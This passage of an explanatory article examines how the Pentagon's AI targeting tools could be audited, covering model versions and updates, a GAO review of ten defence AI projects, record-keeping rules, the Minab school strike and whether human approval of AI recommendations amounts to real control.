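When a supplier leaves, as in this dispute, auditors may also lose access to evidence. Unnamed sources have said that Claude flagged potential targets in the war with Iran. To test that claim, an investigator would want to give the same material to the version of Claude that the Pentagon was using at the time. If the Pentagon has not kept a copy it can run, it would need help from a company it is fighting in court. A contract could prevent this by requiring the supplier to preserve every version used in operations, or to deposit the weights with a third party that both sides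 trust.

### Updates after approval

An audit applies to one version of a model, and a supplier that provides AI as a service can replace that version. Even an unchanged model may become less reliable as real conditions diverge from its training data, which GAO lists among the concerns about buying AI. Under the January strategy, an audit that began on the day of a model's public release would have to finish within 30 days.

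An update can change which mistakes a recogniser makes without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose an old recogniser and its replacement each label 2,970 of 3,000 stored images correctly, or 99 per cent. If both fail on the same 30 images, the operators' experience of the old version still applies. If the replacement fails on 30 different images, the update has removed 30 mistakes that operators had learned to expect and introduced 30 that they have never seen.

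Auditors can tell the two cases apart by running both versions on the same images and looking at every image where their outputs differ. This is much quicker than a full audit, but it needs images that the supplier has never had.

### GAO's review of ten projects

Checking updates and monitoring models in service takes people and a rule that somebody has to do it. GAO looked for both in its report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, and asked an official in each about one project. Some of the projects identify targets, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ and EconoTimes give these results:

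| Subject of the question | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Requirements aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets | Four said they were not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks identified in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance, or under way | Nine |
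| Oversight activities set up in guidance, or under way | Seven |

The tenets are six general aims from a May 2021 memorandum, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction, so officials who ignored the tenets were not breaking a rule. KJZZ reports that the four projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that no requirement matched them, which rules out even partial alignment. Czyz said some projects were at an early stage.

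The six officials who had identified risks may well be running their projects better than the four who had not, since any system that identifies targets carries some risk. The three who did not know about monitoring are harder to excuse. If nobody has decided who will monitor a recogniser in service, the netting in the earlier example could spread for a long time before anyone noticed.

GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the department. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of between about 12 and 74 per cent. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show the effects of that strategy's emphasis on speed. The answers also come from officials describing their own projects, and an office could give all the right answers and still have a recogniser that relies on grass.

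The department's Responsible AI Division is understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured the office above the division. The department leaves most of the implementation to the services and agencies, so the division does not have to audit every project itself. But the services and agencies look to the department's central offices for help, and six of the ten said that shared resources and practices would make it easier to apply the tenets.

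They got little of that help. The working council through which they were supposed to cooperate did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had faced problems in that period that collaboration could have eased. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The staff shortage predates the current restructuring. In December 2023, GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, so it could not forecast how many people it would need.

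GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a program that drafts supply forms, but nobody can tell whether it is true of a target recogniser without knowing how imperfect the recogniser is. The seven empty posts were meant to support the work of finding that out.

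### Rules for keeping records

Auditors and investigators can use only saved records. A Pentagon software instruction of September 2026 requires a record of models, versions and datasets. Auditors could use this record to confirm that the version in service is the one they tested, and to look for gaps in its training data. They would need more than this to reconstruct a single decision, because one version may process thousands of images or briefs in a day.

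Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Military Times still cited the 2023 text as the department's rule in September 2026. Because the requirement applies to weapons, it may not cover a program that only recommends targets to a person. A weapon can also allow an operator to exercise judgement without recording whether they did.

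The UK Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in 2022. In 2024 it issued more detailed directives for the whole of defence in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, according to its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). As written, JSP 936 is firmer than the American tenets. But the ministry's own Responsible AI Senior Officers wrote the 2025 report, while GAO works for Congress, not the department it reviews. An outside review of British projects would be better evidence of whether they follow JSP 936.

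### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. American military investigators have said US forces probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not released the investigators' findings by the September hearing, more than six months after the strike.

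The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had been there for several years before the strike. Reuters found that it had its own website and was active on social media.

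These facts suggest, but do not prove, that the Americans may have used an old record that still listed the building as part of the base. Nor has anyone publicly shown that AI helped select the school. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether it had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon's general position is that people make the lethal decisions and that it follows the law when it uses AI. That does not answer the question, because a person may approve a target that a program has proposed.

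A yes or no would not settle the matter either. A "yes" might mean only that an officer looked up the base on Maven's map, and a "no" would not rule out that another program was involved. AI could also have contributed by omission, for instance if a language model summarised the file on the base and left out a report of children in the building. If officers working without AI would have relied on the same old record, the strike might have happened anyway.

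### What an investigator would need

Several things can lead to a strike on the wrong building, and an investigator would need different records to check each one.

| Possible cause | Records that could confirm it or rule it out |
|---|---|
| An old entry listed the building as military | The target file as it stood that day, with the date and source of every entry |
| A recogniser mislabelled the building | The image, the model version, the label and the score |
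| A language model recommended the building | The complete brief, the model version and settings, the original output and any chain of thought |
| An officer overlooked a warning | What the screen showed, for how long, and which buttons the officer pressed |
| The missile missed its aim point | The coordinates that the crew entered, and the flight data |

More than one of these can be true of the same strike. For example, a language model might recommend striking a building because of an old entry, and an officer might then overlook a warning about it.

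Investigators need records from the day under investigation, because staff may since have corrected an error in the target file, and an updated model may give a different answer. They also need to know that nobody has altered the records. One common safeguard is a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different hash, so if the unit sends the hash to another organisation on the day, anyone can later recalculate it from the file and compare the two.

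Chapa told the hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards how a more complex system arrived at a recommendation. With good records, including the original brief and the same version of the model, an investigator can change one item in the brief at a time and see which items affected the recommendation. The difficulty remains, however, because an investigator who can reproduce an output still has to explain it.

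Someone then has to connect those records with what happened on the ground, and the Pentagon has lost some of its capacity to do this. In 2022, it adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. According to Military Times, an inspector general's review released in May found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

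Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the hearing that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include information about AI involvement, which the law does not specifically require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to collect data from its operations and review whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets.

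Klasing's proposal would be easier to carry out, but a list of incidents cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more likely. In an invented example, 6 of 2,000 AI-assisted strikes and 3 of 500 other strikes hit the wrong building. The AI-assisted strikes account for twice as many mistakes, but their error rate is half as high (0.3 per cent against 0.6). Calculating these rates requires the kind of data that Feldstein asked for. The comparison would still be unfair if officers used AI mainly for easier targets, so the records would also have to describe the targets.

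Reviewing thousands of strikes in detail would take a long time. If reviewers checked a random 300 out of 2,000 and found no mistakes, the full set could still contain as many as 18, at the 95 per cent level used for the failure-rate bound. Reviewers should therefore investigate every strike with a credible report of civilian deaths, and use the random sample to look for mistakes that nobody has reported.

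### Whether a person really decided

An auditor could also check the Pentagon's statement that people make the decisions. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She gave no measurements, but her argument fits the experiments in which people accepted wrong advice under time pressure.

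Records of what officers did would help to test whether they had real control. If an officer approved 200 recommendations in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and never opened the images behind them, the approval was probably a formality. A slower pace would be weaker evidence of real control, because an officer can spend ten minutes on a recommendation without seeing any evidence against it.

An exercise can provide better evidence if the organisers plant wrong recommendations and keep to the pace officers would face in war. Mysyshyn also wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system. If officers in such an exercise approved nearly every planted mistake, their approval would have protected very few civilians, even though the Pentagon could truthfully say that a person had approved each target.

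Some mistakes come from the rules that people set before a system runs. Feldstein gave the example of commanders who decide that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable for a military objective. The system then works within that limit, and an auditor who confirmed this would find no fault in it. Investigators therefore need the commanders' instructions as well as the system's records.

Feldstein also told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Such a program could compare an old target file with recent satellite pictures and warn that a wall now separates one building from the rest of a base. The warning would be useful only if an officer had time to act on it, and investigators would need a record of whether anyone did.
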